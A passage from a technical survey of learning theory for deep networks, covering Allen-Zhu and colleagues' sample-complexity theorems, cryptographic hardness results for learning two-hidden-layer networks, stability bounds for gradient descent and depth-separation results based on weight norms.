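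### What "almost independent" of the width means

Allen-Zhu and colleagues describe the sample complexity as "(almost) independent of $m$" because the width appears in the formula for $N$ only inside the logarithms that $\tilde\Omega$ hides. Suppose these logarithms contribute a factor of $(\log m)^c$ for some constant $c$, which the theorem doesn't specify. Increasing the width from $10^4$ to $10^8$ doubles $\log m$, so the bound grows by a factor of $2^c$, while the number of weights between the hidden layers grows by a factor of $10^8$.

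The number of examples needed is polynomial in the size and complexity of the target network, and polylogarithmic in the size of the learner network. One of the NeurIPS reviewers was puzzled that the paper describes the sample complexity as both polynomial and polylogarithmic in the network size, but the two descriptions refer to different networks.

The claim holds only above the minimum width $M$, which depends on the target and the accuracy. For a learner of fixed width, this limits how complicated the target and how small $\varepsilon_0$ can be. Allen-Zhu and colleagues take this as a reason why wider networks often have lower test error. Widening the network adds more complicated functions to the class it can compete with, which can lower OPT, while the number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with width.

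Wider networks do take more computation to train. The number of SGD steps in Algorithm 2 is polynomial in $m$, and each step updates about $m^2$ weights. Since the sample size $N$ hardly grows with the width, SGD on a very wide network has to reuse the same examples many times.

The training settings also change with the width. The step size shrinks as a power of $m$, and the penalty weight $\lambda_w$ grows almost as fast as $m^3$. This weight depends on the target's complexity too, so anyone running the procedure has to know that complexity or guess an upper bound for it.

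Another reviewer questioned the step size. In the theorem for one hidden layer, it is inversely proportional to the width, which keeps the weight changes small enough for the width to cancel from the generalization bound. The reviewer suspected that the independence from width might just result from training narrower networks with larger steps. To test this, the reviewer trained three-layer networks of width 50 to 1,600 on synthetic data, with standard initialization and a learning rate that fell in inverse proportion to the width, from 0.128 to 0.004. The norms in the bound fell by at most a factor of 2 while the width grew by a factor of 32. Allen-Zhu and colleagues replied with a plot showing that the norms do fall in inverse proportion to the width in their own setting, and the reviewer raised the paper's score. The experiment doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, but it suggests that the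 theorem's explanation may not carry over to networks trained in the usual way.

### The theorem for one hidden layer

Allen-Zhu and colleagues also prove a simpler result, Theorem 1, for networks with one hidden layer. The target functions are

$$f_r^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{p}a^*_{r,i}\,\langle u^*_i,x\rangle\,\phi_i\big(\langle w^*_i,x\rangle\big)$$

with vectors $u^*_i$ and $w^*_i$ of length 1, so each smooth neuron comes with a linear factor. The learner is a ReLU network with $m$ hidden neurons, whose incoming weights are the only ones that change. Plain SGD is enough, without perturbations, random signs, regularizer or shrinking, although the output weights have to start out small, at a size of about $\varepsilon$.

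For any $\varepsilon$ below $1/(pk\,\mathfrak C_s(\phi,1))$ and any width above a polynomial in $\mathfrak C_\varepsilon(\phi,1)$ and $1/\varepsilon$, it is enough to take

$$T=\tilde\Theta\left(\frac{\mathfrak C_s(\phi,1)^2\,k^3p^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

steps. The population risk, averaged over these steps, is then at most $\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon$ in expectation over the randomness of SGD. There is no factor $1+\gamma$, and the two measures have their intended roles, with $\mathfrak C_s$ setting the number of steps and $\mathfrak C_\varepsilon$ the width.

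SGD uses one example per step, so $T$ steps need only $T$ fresh examples. Because no example is reused, there is no gap between training and population risk to bound. The theorem also covers repeated sampling from a fixed training set, for which the published proof needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ examples. Allen-Zhu and colleagues say they know how to reduce this to $1/\varepsilon^2$ but left the argument out because it is complicated and has little to do with neural networks.

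Theorem 1 is easier to prove because training a wide network with one hidden layer is almost a convex problem, so the number of steps depends on the width only through logarithms. With two hidden layers, the changes in $W$ and $V$ multiply each other, and the problem is not close to convex.

### Training without the random signs

The random signs $\Sigma$ do the most to remove the width from the three-layer bound. The long version of the paper has a third theorem, for a variant of the procedure that leaves them out and keeps everything else. Theorem 3 gives the same guarantee on the risk, but the number of examples has to satisfy

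$$N\ge\tilde\Omega\big(M\,m^{3/2}\big).$$

This grows quickly with the width, but it is still an improvement on parameter counting for very wide networks, because the matrix between the hidden layers alone has $m^2$ entries. At $m=10{,}000$, for example, $m^{3/2}$ is a million and $m^2$ is a hundred million. With the factor $M$ included, however, $Mm^{3/2}$ is smaller than $m^2$ only when $m>M^2$. If the minimum width is 1,000, the network needs more than a million neurons per layer before Theorem 3 requires fewer examples than there are parameters.

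Allen-Zhu and colleagues call their estimate for this variant "very crude" and did not try hard to improve the exponent. Without the random signs, their estimate of the error from treating the network as a simpler, quadratic function is too large to give a better bound. Theorem 3 therefore doesn't show that training without random signs needs more data. It also doesn't settle whether sample complexity remains nearly independent of width for a procedure closer to ordinary SGD.

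### One sine neuron in numbers

Theorem 1 is explicit enough to evaluate numerically. The simplest interesting target is a single neuron with $\phi(z)=\sin z$ and one output, so $p=k=1$. If the linear factor is the last coordinate of $x$, which is always $1/2$, the target is $\tfrac12\sin(\langle w^*,x\rangle)$ for an unknown direction $w^*$.

The Taylor coefficients of the sine are $1/i!$ in absolute value for odd $i$ and zero for even $i$, so

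$$\mathfrak C_s(\sin,1)=C^*\left(\frac{2^{1.75}}{1!}+\frac{4^{1.75}}{3!}+\frac{6^{1.75}}{5!}+\cdots\right)\approx C^*(3.36+1.89+0.19+\cdots)\approx5.45\,C^*.$$

With the suggested value $C^*=10^4$, this is about 54,500. The theorem requires $\varepsilon<1/\mathfrak C_s$, so the largest permitted error is about $1.8\times10^{-5}$. At this error, ignoring constants and logarithms,

$$T\approx\frac{\mathfrak C_s^2}{\varepsilon^2}=\mathfrak C_s^4\approx(5.45\times10^4)^4\approx9\times10^{18}.$$

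That is close to $10^{19}$ examples to learn one sine wave in an unknown direction. Accepting an error of 0.01 would not reduce this number, because the theorem doesn't cover errors that large. The classical upper bound for the network of width 10,000 in the first section was about 8 billion divided by $\varepsilon^2$. At the same $\varepsilon$, that is about $2\times10^{19}$, which is not meaningfully worse.

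Even $10^{19}$ is too low, because the bound contains powers of $\log m$. The first part of $\mathfrak C_\varepsilon(\sin,1)$ is $\sinh(C^*)$, or about $10^{4342}$ when $C^*=10^4$. The minimum width is a polynomial in this number, so $\log m$ is at least of order 10,000. The three-layer theorem gives a much larger bound, because $\mathfrak C_\varepsilon$ appears in the bound on $N$ itself. For one sine neuron with $\Phi(z)=z$, the theorem requires a number of examples with more than 17,000 digits.

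Almost all of this comes from $C^*$, a constant that makes the proof work and nobody has tried to make small. If we could set $C^*=1$, the same formula would give about 880 examples at an error of 0.18. Allen-Zhu and colleagues used training sets of 1,000 examples in their experiments with the much more complicated test function above. Neither theorem can predict how many examples a practical problem takes, but both are useful for showing how the bounds scale. In Theorem 1, doubling the number of target neurons or halving the error quadruples the number of examples, while doubling the width of the learner hardly changes it.

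## What the theorem assumes and what hardness results rule out

Some of the three-layer theorem's assumptions only simplify the proof, and a longer proof might not need them. Others are necessary in some form, because without them the theorem would give a fast algorithm for problems that cryptographers believe cannot be solved quickly.

### The loss and the training procedure

The loss has to be convex in the prediction because the proof compares the current network with a better one nearby. Moving the prediction a little toward a better one lowers a convex loss by at least a proportional amount. A nonconvex loss can rise along the way, and training could get stuck. Because the slope of the loss is limited, a network that matches the target function to within $\varepsilon$ has a risk at most $\varepsilon$ higher than the target's.

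Allen-Zhu and colleagues give two examples of losses the theorem covers: cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and squared error with bounded labels. Squared error also needs bounded predictions, since its slope grows with the size of the mistake. Counting wrong answers doesn't qualify, because the loss on each example jumps from 0 to 1. For classification, the theorem therefore bounds a substitute loss, not the error rate itself.

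The width-free bound depends on the weight changes being spread over many neurons, and only the regularizer ensures this in the proof. The penalty uses an exponent of 4, but any exponent above 2 works, which excludes ordinary weight decay because its exponent is exactly 2. Allen-Zhu and colleagues explain in Theorem 1 why networks with one hidden layer generalize without a penalty, but they leave open why three-layer networks do.

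The added noise smooths out the kinks of ReLU. If we treated the second derivative as zero everywhere, we would wrongly conclude that every piecewise linear function is convex. Dropping the random signs raises the proven sample complexity to order $Mm^{3/2}$ (Theorem 3).

Allen-Zhu and colleagues keep the output weights at their random initial values for simplicity. If the output weights changed too, three sets of changes would multiply each other instead of two, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

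The factor $1+\gamma$ matters when the labels are noisy, because more data can't remove the extra risk of $\gamma\,\mathrm{OPT}$ that it allows.

### Large weights and long inputs

The theorem assumes that inputs and target weights both have length 1. These amount to one assumption about scale, because a target neuron depends only on the inner product $\langle w^*,x\rangle$. If the weights or the inputs are $B$ times longer, we can rescale them to length 1 and replace $\phi(z)$ with $\phi(Bz)$. This multiplies the $i$-th Taylor coefficient by $B^i$, so the complexity $\mathfrak C_s(\phi,1)$ becomes $\mathfrak C_s(\phi,B)$.

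How much a larger $B$ increases the number of SGD steps depends on the function. For $\phi(z)=z^2$, going from $B=1$ to $B=10$ multiplies $\mathfrak C_s$ by 100 and the number of SGD steps in Theorem 1 by 10,000 at the same $\varepsilon$. For $\phi(z)=\sin z$, the same change raises $\mathfrak C_s$ from about $5.45\,C^*$ to about $770{,}000\,C^*$, which multiplies the number of steps by roughly 20 billion. The same thing happens one layer up, where an inner function $\phi(z)=Cz$ turns the outer function into $\Phi(Cz)$.

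The sigmoid is even worse, because the complexity of $\mathrm{sigmoid}(Bz)$ is infinite once $B$ exceeds $\pi$, for the same reason that the complexity of $\tanh 2z$ is infinite. A polynomial can replace the function, but its degree must grow in proportion to $B$, and its complexity grows exponentially with the degree.

Long inputs are common. For example, a vector with $d$ independent standard Gaussian entries has length about $\sqrt d$, so for $d=100$ a target neuron with weights of length 1 already corresponds to $B\approx10$.

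### The price of a ReLU target

The learner is a ReLU network, but the theorem doesn't directly apply to ReLU targets, because ReLU has no Taylor series around its kink at zero. The obvious remedy is to approximate it with a smooth function. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that there are functions within $\varepsilon$ of ReLU on $[-1,1]$ with complexity

$$\mathfrak C_\varepsilon(\phi,1)=2^{O(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

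Halving the error therefore squares the complexity, up to constants in the exponent. The exponential comes from approximating ReLU with polynomials. Sergei Bernstein showed in 1914 that the best polynomial of degree $n$ approximates $|z|$ on $[-1,1]$ with error about $0.28/n$. Since ReLU is $(z+|z|)/2$, the error for ReLU is half that. Reaching an error of 0.01 takes degree 14, and 0.001 takes degree 140.

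With $C^*=10^4$, the degree-14 term in $\mathfrak C_\varepsilon$ contains a factor of $10^{56}$. Even when the outer function is the identity, the bound on $N$ contains at least the fourth power of $\mathfrak C_\varepsilon(\phi,1)$, so the bound has more than 200 digits. A smaller $C^*$ would lower the bound but wouldn't remove the problem, because the coefficients of good approximations to ReLU also grow exponentially with the degree.

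The theorem shows that a ReLU network can learn a sine but not that it can learn a single ReLU, because the proof builds each target neuron by averaging over a huge number of learner neurons with random directions. The kinks of these neurons lie in different places, so the average is smooth. To produce one sharp kink, the average has to cancel the contributions of almost all neurons except those that point in the right direction. Allen-Zhu and colleagues say that a polynomial or subexponential sample bound for ReLU targets would be of great interest. They also cite work indicating that ReLU could be hard to learn for algorithms such as SGD.

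### Statistical and computational limits

All of these requirements come from the computation needed to find the best small network, not from a lack of information in the data. The first section's VC bound for the small network covers ReLU neurons and does not depend on the size of the weights.

The training procedure in the theorem runs in time polynomial in the width and the complexity of the target. The theorem's complexity measures must therefore be large for any class of functions that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn.

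Allen-Zhu and colleagues use this reasoning to show that the extra difficulty of learning a target with large weights is partly unavoidable. Consider a single target neuron $\mathrm{sigmoid}(B\langle w^*,x\rangle)$. For large $B$, its output is close to 0 on one side of a hyperplane and close to 1 on the other, with a thin transition between them. The neuron is then almost a half-space classifier, which labels points by their side of the hyperplane.

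Suppose the labels are 0 and 1 and the loss is the absolute difference between prediction and label. The risk of the steep sigmoid is then nearly the error rate of the half-space. If a learner outputs a function $F$ whose risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the best steep sigmoid's, we can clip $F(x)$ to the range from 0 to 1 and predict 1 with that probability. The expected error rate is at most $\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon$. An efficient agnostic learner for one sigmoid with polynomially large weights would therefore give an efficient agnostic learner for half-spaces.

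When some half-space classifies every example correctly, linear programming finds one quickly. The agnostic problem, where even the best half-space makes mistakes, seems to be much harder, and it has no polynomial-time algorithm if the random K-XOR assumption holds. That assumption concerns large systems of equations, each giving the parity (odd or even) of the sum of $K$ randomly chosen unknown bits. It is that no fast algorithm can distinguish a system in which some choice of bits satisfies nearly all the equations from one with purely random right-hand sides. If the assumption holds, no theorem of this kind can guarantee a running time polynomial in $B$ for every activation function and every distribution, but this doesn't imply that the running time has to be fully exponential.

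### Two hidden layers with exact labels

The sigmoid argument relies on noisy labels and an unfavorable distribution of inputs. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, showed that learning remains hard without either. Their inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions, and the labels are exactly $f(x)$, where $f$ is a ReLU network with two hidden layers whose size and weights are at most polynomial in $d$. The learner may output any function (improper learning), but its expected squared error must be below some $1/\mathrm{poly}(d)$.

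The first of their two results concerns statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm never sees individual examples. It asks for the average of a bounded function of $x$ and $y$, and gets an answer that is correct to within a tolerance $\tau$. Noisy gradient descent and most other methods with proven guarantees for learning networks fit this description. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and any tolerance $\tau\ge2^{-(\log d)^{2-\alpha}}$, such an algorithm needs at least

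$$\Omega\!\left(2^{2^{(\log d)^\alpha}}\,\tau^2\right)$$

queries. This grows faster than any power of $d$, and the proof uses no unproven assumption.

The second result covers every polynomial-time algorithm, but it assumes that Learning with Rounding (LWR) is hard. In LWR, there is a secret vector $w$ of $n$ whole numbers modulo $q$. Each example consists of a random vector $x$ and a label, which is $w\cdot x$ modulo $q$ rounded to one of $p$ levels. The problem is to distinguish these labels from random ones. When $q$ is polynomial in $n$, a polynomial-time learner for networks with two hidden layers would solve LWR in quasipolynomial time, which is only slightly more than polynomial.

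Both proofs embed a hard problem about discrete inputs in a network with Gaussian inputs. The simplest case uses parities, where the label is whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Statistical query algorithms need exponentially many queries to learn parities. The signs of a Gaussian vector's coordinates form a string of fair random bits. A ReLU network is continuous and can't compute these signs exactly, but it can approximate them with a steep ramp near zero. Chen and colleagues add neurons that detect when a coordinate lands on a ramp and then, except in very rare cases, set the output to zero. Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi had invented this kind of construction for three hidden layers, and Chen and colleagues reduced this to two.

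Chen and colleagues point out that the first result would be less convincing if it relied only on parities. An algorithm that sees individual examples can select the inputs where the output reveals the parity, then solve linear equations for the hidden subset. They therefore give a second proof of the statistical query bound using LWR functions, for which no such shortcut was known.

### How secure the assumption is

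LWR is a close relative of Learning with Errors (LWE), a standard basis for cryptography in which small random errors replace the rounding. For suitable parameters, LWE is as hard as the worst cases of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in high dimensions). This guarantee doesn't fully carry over to LWR. The best reduction that Chen and colleagues cite for polynomial $q$ requires $q$ to be at least of order (number of samples) $\times\,(\text{error size})\times p$. A learner may use any polynomial number of samples, and this condition fails when the number is large enough. The hardness of LWR is therefore a separate conjecture here. The evidence for it in 2022 was that several proposed encryption schemes relied on it and that a less standard variant of LWE reduces to LWR.

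An attack on one of these schemes at a particular key size wouldn't refute the conjecture, which is about how the running time grows with $n$. A quasipolynomial algorithm for LWR would undermine the second result but not the first.

*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that even networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn when the labels contain Gaussian noise of polynomially small size, assuming that a continuous version of LWE is hard. The proof starts from a single periodic neuron. This is consistent with Theorem 1, in which the complexity of $\sin(Bz)$ grows exponentially with $B$.

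Letting the learner choose its own inputs and ask for their labels doesn't always help either. Chen and colleagues show that ReLU networks of some constant depth remain hard to learn this way if LWE is hard. An efficient algorithm exists for networks with one hidden layer.

### Why the three-layer theorem survives

The hard networks of Chen and colleagues have the same number of hidden layers as the learner of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, and the theorem about that learner makes no assumption about the distribution of the data. The two results are still compatible, because the theorem's bounds are polynomial in the complexity of the target, and the hard networks are polynomial in size but not in complexity.

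In the parity construction, the ramps have slopes of order $d^{10}$, so a smooth function that follows one must have very high complexity. Approximating a ReLU to accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes complexity $2^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$, which becomes exponential in a power of $d$ at the required accuracy of $1/\mathrm{poly}(d)$. The theorem still holds for these targets, but the width and sample size it requires are too large to be useful.

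If the hard LWR networks had smooth approximations of polynomial complexity, the three-layer theorem would imply that they can be learned in polynomial time, which would break LWR. So if LWR is hard, not all ReLU targets have such approximations. A better bound has to restrict the ReLU networks, for example by limiting their weights or the accuracy. The hard networks are artificial, so this result doesn't show that functions of practical interest are hard to learn.

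### Plain gradient descent and stability

Other researchers have tried to do without the special training procedure. One approach uses algorithmic stability, the idea that if replacing one training example hardly changes the trained weights, the network should do about as well on a new example as on one it has seen.

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, applied this to three-layer networks trained by ordinary gradient descent, with no regularizer, noise or random signs. The loss is squared error, the output weights are fixed at $\pm1$, and the activation must be bounded and twice differentiable, like the sigmoid or tanh. The network is

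$$F_{\mathbf W}(x)=\frac1{m^c}\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\sigma\Big(\frac1{m^c}\sum_{s=1}^m W^{(2)}_{is}\,\sigma\big(W^{(1)}_{s}x\big)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is that activation and $c$ is between $1/2$ and 1, with $1/2$ itself excluded. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$, the expected generalization gap is at most

$$\left(\frac{4e\,\eta\hat\rho}{N}+\frac{4e^2\eta^2\hat\rho^2t}{N^2}\right)\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}\mathbb E\,\hat R(F_{\mathbf W_j}),$$

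where $\hat\rho$ is a constant that limits how fast the gradient changes. The sum contains the training risk at every earlier step, so, unlike uniform stability, this bound depends on the labels and is larger for labels that take longer to fit.

Width matters because stability arguments work best for convex losses, and the loss of a wide network is nearly convex in its weights. With two hidden layers, the curvature also depends on how large the weights have become. Wang and colleagues first prove a crude limit on how far the weights move, use it to bound the curvature, and then use that bound to prove a tighter limit on the movement.

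If the best weights $\mathbf W^*$ have a norm of at most 1 and $c\ge9/16$, a width of order $N^2$ gives an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt N$. With $N=10{,}000$ examples, that is a width of $10^8$, ignoring constants. If $\mathbf W^*$ has zero risk, the excess risk falls to order $1/N$, but the width rises to order $N^4$.

The condition on $\mathbf W^*$ is very restrictive. Because the activation is bounded, a short calculation shows that the best network's output differs from a constant by at most order $m^{1-2c}\|\mathbf W^*\|$. For $c=9/16$, $m=10^8$ and norm 1, this is about 0.1. It shrinks to zero as the width grows, so the best network becomes almost constant and leaves little to learn. Wang and colleagues note a similar restriction for one hidden layer when $c>3/4$. With one hidden layer, $c=1/2$ avoids the problem, with a width of order $N^{3/2}$. With two, their bound on the movement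 of the weights at $c=1/2$ contains a term that doubles with every step, and they leave this case open.

### Successors from 2024 to 2026

Later results get around this by assuming that the neural tangent kernel's features, which are fixed at initialization, suit the data. For classification, they assume a margin $\mu$, meaning that some linear combination of these features, with a coefficient vector of length 1, has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least $\mu$ on every example.

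*Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar, 2024) uses stability to get a rate of order $1/(\mu^2N)$ for smooth activations, with a factor exponential in the depth. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proves a rate of order $L^6/(\mu^2N)$ for ReLU networks with $L$ hidden layers. It returns to Rademacher complexity because the stability proofs need smooth activations. The minimum width is of order $L^{16}/\mu^8$, up to logarithms. For $L=2$ and $\mu=0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, a reasonable number of examples (64,000) brings the bound down to 0.1, but the required width is impractical, at about $6.6\times10^{12}$ neurons per layer.

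For regression, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, study ReLU networks trained by ordinary gradient descent or SGD. They measure the smoothness of the target relative to the kernel by a number $\beta>0$ and the richness of the kernel by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. When $2\beta+\alpha>1$, the excess risk is of order

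$$N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+\alpha)},$$

up to logarithms, which is the best possible rate under these conditions. The comparison is with the best predictor of any kind, so there is no factor $1+\gamma$. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* obtains the same rate for smooth activations.

The table compares the results for two hidden layers, without constants and logarithms. The row for Zhou and colleagues uses $\beta=1/2$ and $\alpha=1$.

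| Source | Training and activation | Main condition | Minimum width | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Modified SGD, ReLU | Compares only with smooth targets | Polynomial in target complexity and $1/\varepsilon$ | $\gamma\,\mathrm{OPT}$ plus $N^{-1/2}$ at fixed complexity |
| Wang and colleagues | Gradient descent, smooth | $\lVert\mathbf W^*\rVert\le1$ | $N^2$ | $N^{-1/2}$ |
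| Wang and colleagues | Gradient descent, smooth | The same, with zero risk | $N^4$ | $N^{-1}$ |
| Taheri and colleagues | Gradient descent, smooth | Kernel margin $\mu$ | $\mu^{-16}$ | $\mu^{-2}N^{-1}$ |
| Li and colleagues | Gradient descent, ReLU | Kernel margin $\mu$ | $\mu^{-8}$ | $\mu^{-2}N^{-1}$ |
| Zhou and colleagues | Gradient descent or SGD, ReLU | Target in the kernel's function space | Larger of $N^{7.5}$ and $d^3N^{3.5}$ | $N^{-1/2}$ |

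Once the network is wide enough, making it wider does not increase the error in any of these results. But in the results of Wang et al. and Zhou et al., the required width grows with the size of the training set. With 1,000 examples, the required width in the last row is already above $10^{22}$.

Two other stability papers address different questions. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (2025) proves bounds for deep networks trained by a method that uses approximate curvature information. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) studies the network with the smallest weights among those that fit the data exactly, without analyzing training. Even if such a network has a stable group of early layers, the later layers can make it unstable if no low-rank layer follows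 that group.

The hardness results also apply to the gradient descent theorems, since gradient descent on a network of polynomial width takes polynomial time. If LWR is hard, the networks of Chen and colleagues can't all be smooth relative to the kernel in the sense of Zhou and colleagues, with constants polynomial in $d$. Otherwise, ordinary gradient descent would learn them.

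## What three layers gain over two layers and over kernels

None of the theorems covered so far shows that a second hidden layer reduces the number of examples needed to learn a function. One hidden layer, if wide enough, can already approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but a second could still make the function easier to learn. For learners that pick the network with the smallest weights, there is a proof that the second layer can reduce the number of examples exponentially. The evidence for networks trained by gradient descent is more scattered.

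### Representation cost

Amit Daniely showed in 2017 that some functions need exponentially many neurons with one hidden layer but only polynomially many with two. This is no obstacle to a learner with unlimited width. Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024), in *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, therefore count the size of the weights instead. The representation cost of a function $f$ is

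$$R_L(f)=\inf\Big\{\tfrac1L\|\theta\|^2:\ \text{a ReLU network with weights }\theta\text{ and }L\text{ layers of weights computes }f\Big\},$$

where $\|\theta\|^2$ is the sum of the squares of all weights and biases, and the hidden layers can have any width. One hidden layer corresponds to $L=2$ and two hidden layers to $L=3$. Weight decay adds a multiple of $\|\theta\|^2$ to the training risk. If training finds the exact minimum, it therefore minimizes $\hat R(f)+\lambda R_L(f)$ for some $\lambda$.

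With one hidden layer, the representation cost is almost the same as the path norm. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights $w$ (bias included) by $t$ and dividing its outgoing weight $a$ by $t$ leaves the function unchanged. The neuron then contributes $\frac12(t^2\|w\|^2+a^2/t^2)$ to the cost. This is smallest when the two terms are equal, and its minimum is $|a|\|w\|$. Summing these minimums over the neurons gives the path norm, and the output bias $c$ adds $c^2/2$ to the cost.

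By the sampling argument from the section on weight norms, about $3R_2(f)^2/\varepsilon^2$ neurons in one hidden layer are enough to approximate $f$ with a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$. So if a function needs exponentially many neurons, $R_2(f)$ must also be exponentially large, and Daniely's result about width therefore applies to weights too.

### A function that defeats one hidden layer

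That is still only a statement about representing functions. To get one about learning, Parkinson and colleagues use inputs that consist of two vectors $u$ and $v$, drawn independently and uniformly from the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. The label is

$$f_d(u,v)=\psi_{3d}\big(\sqrt d\,\langle u,v\rangle\big),$$

where $\psi_{3d}$ is a sawtooth wave with $3d$ full cycles between $-1$ and 1 that equals zero everywhere else. The inner product of two random unit vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, so roughly two thirds of the inputs land on the wave. For $d=100$ the wave has 300 cycles, and changing the inner product by $1/6000$ is enough to take the label from 0 to 1.

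The learner with one hidden layer gets a generous rule. It looks at every network for which no other network has both a lower training risk and a lower cost, which includes the result of every setting of weight decay. From these it picks the one with the lowest population risk, although a real learner couldn't know which one that is. The learner with two hidden layers has to follow a more realistic rule. It takes a network with training risk at most $\varepsilon/4$ whose cost is as low as possible, and a constant factor of slack in both is allowed. For squared error, the theorem says:

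- With one hidden layer, there is a constant $C_1>0$ such that, for large enough $d$, fewer than $2^{C_1d}$ examples leave an expected error of at least 0.0001.
- With two hidden layers, a number of examples of order $d^{15}\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ brings the error down to $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The first statement also holds for any finite width above three times the number of examples, and the second holds for any width above order $d^{7/2}/\sqrt\varepsilon$, so neither has an upper limit on the width.

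The figure of 0.0001 is small compared with the error of about 0.23 from always predicting zero on this target, so the theorem rules out an accurate fit but not a rough one. Parkinson and colleagues say that larger lower bounds are possible, and that their bounds for two hidden layers are also loose. At $d=100$, $d^{15}$ is $10^{30}$.

### Why the cheapest fit is the wrong one

With one hidden layer, the rule fails because fitting the data point by point is far cheaper than representing the true function.

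Random points on high-dimensional spheres are far apart. The probability that some two of $N$ inputs lie within distance $\eta$ of each other is less than $N^2\eta^{d-1}$, which is tiny for large $d$ unless $\eta$ is close to 1 or $N$ is enormous. So for each training input there is a thin slab of space, at right angles to that input, that contains no other training input. Three ReLU neurons make a tent-shaped function that equals 1 at the chosen input and 0 outside its slab. Multiplying each tent by its label and adding them all up gives a network with $3N$ neurons that fits the data exactly. With probability at least one half, its cost is at most

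$$32\sqrt2\;N^{(d+3)/(d-1)},$$

which is nearly proportional to $N$ in high dimensions.

By contrast, the true function requires a huge total weight, because it has almost no correlation with any single neuron. Each neuron responds to only one direction in the combined input $(u,v)$, whereas the function is a wave in the inner product of $u$ and $v$. The argument relies on this wave being far from every polynomial of degree below $2d$. Such a polynomial changes sign at most $2d-1$ times, so it keeps the same sign throughout at least $d+1$ of the wave's $3d$ cycles, and that sign is wrong for half of each of those cycles.

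For $d=100$ and a million examples, the tents have a cost of at most about $8\times10^7$. The inequalities in the proof imply that any one-hidden-layer network with an error below 0.00027 has a cost of at least about $2\times10^{12}$. Because the tents already have zero training risk, the rule never selects a network with a higher cost than theirs, so it can't select one with an error below 0.00027.

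With two hidden layers the target is cheap. The inner product is a sum of squares,

$$\langle u,v\rangle=\sum_{i=1}^d\Big(\frac{u_i+v_i}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2-1,$$

so the first hidden layer can approximate each square by a piecewise linear function, and the second can compute the sawtooth exactly with $6d+2$ neurons. The total cost is of order $d^{5/2}$ however finely the first layer approximates the squares. For networks of cost at most $M$, the peeling bound of Neyshabur and colleagues gives a Rademacher complexity of order $M^{3/2}/\sqrt N$. The squared error multiplies this by another $M^{3/2}$, because its slope grows with the size of the predictions. The generalization gap is then of order $M^3/\sqrt N$, and setting $M=d^{5/2}$ gives the factor $d^{15}$.

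### No gap in the other direction

Could some functions be easy to learn with one hidden layer and hard with two? A second theorem excludes an exponential gap of this kind, for inputs with the same distribution and labels between $-1$ and 1. If the one-hidden-layer rule reaches error $\varepsilon$ with $m_2(\varepsilon)$ examples, the two-hidden-layer rule reaches it with

$$O\!\left(\frac{\big(d+m_2(\varepsilon/64)^{(d+3)/(d-1)}\big)^6\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

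The proof again uses the tents to bound the representation cost of whatever the one-hidden-layer rule outputs. If that rule succeeds, some network with one hidden layer and low representation cost is therefore close to the target. Adding a layer that passes its input through unchanged turns this network into one with two hidden layers. A pair of ReLU neurons can pass on one coordinate because $z=\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)$, and the new representation cost is at most $\frac43(d+R_2)$.

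The sixth power makes this a weak guarantee in practice. If 1,000 examples are enough with one hidden layer and $d=100$, the bound with two is about $8\times10^{18}/\varepsilon^2$ examples, ignoring constants. The theorem shows that the second hidden layer doesn't require exponentially more examples, but it could still be a disadvantage on an ordinary problem.

Parkinson and colleagues also point out that their target becomes arbitrarily steep as $d$ grows, and that functions that oscillate this fast may not be typical of those found in practice.

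### Does SGD find the smallest weights?

Both theorems assume that the learner minimizes the norm exactly or to within a constant factor, but neither gives a method for doing so. Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, tested whether SGD achieves this minimization in a simple case. The inputs are random vectors of $d$ signs, scaled to length 1, and the label is the product of six of the signs. The learner is a network with one hidden layer, and SGD trains only the weights into that layer.

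Small-norm solutions exist for this problem. One can train 200 neurons on the six relevant coordinates alone and then give every other coordinate a weight of zero. The resulting weight matrix has a Frobenius norm of about $9.7\sqrt d$ and a squared error of at most 0.12. Copying the neurons and rescaling them gives equally good networks of greater width. SGD, which has to find the six coordinates by itself, did much worse, even after a search over learning rates, weight decay and width:

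| | $d=40$ | $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Widths tried | 200 to 100,000 | 200 to 50,000 |
| Test error of the constructed network | At most 0.12 | At most 0.12 |
| Best test error with SGD | 0.69 | 0.98 |

Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. SGD also never found weights with both a low training error and a norm close to that of the constructed network. According to norm-based theory, a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough here if the learner finds a small-norm solution, but the constant is large. At these sample sizes the Rademacher bound for matrices of norm $9.7\sqrt d$ is still about 1.7 and 0.87, so the theory doesn't guarantee success even for an exact minimizer. But the experiment shows that SGD with weight decay can end up far from the minimum, so a theorem about minimum-norm networks may not describe trained ones.

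### Trained networks on synthetic data

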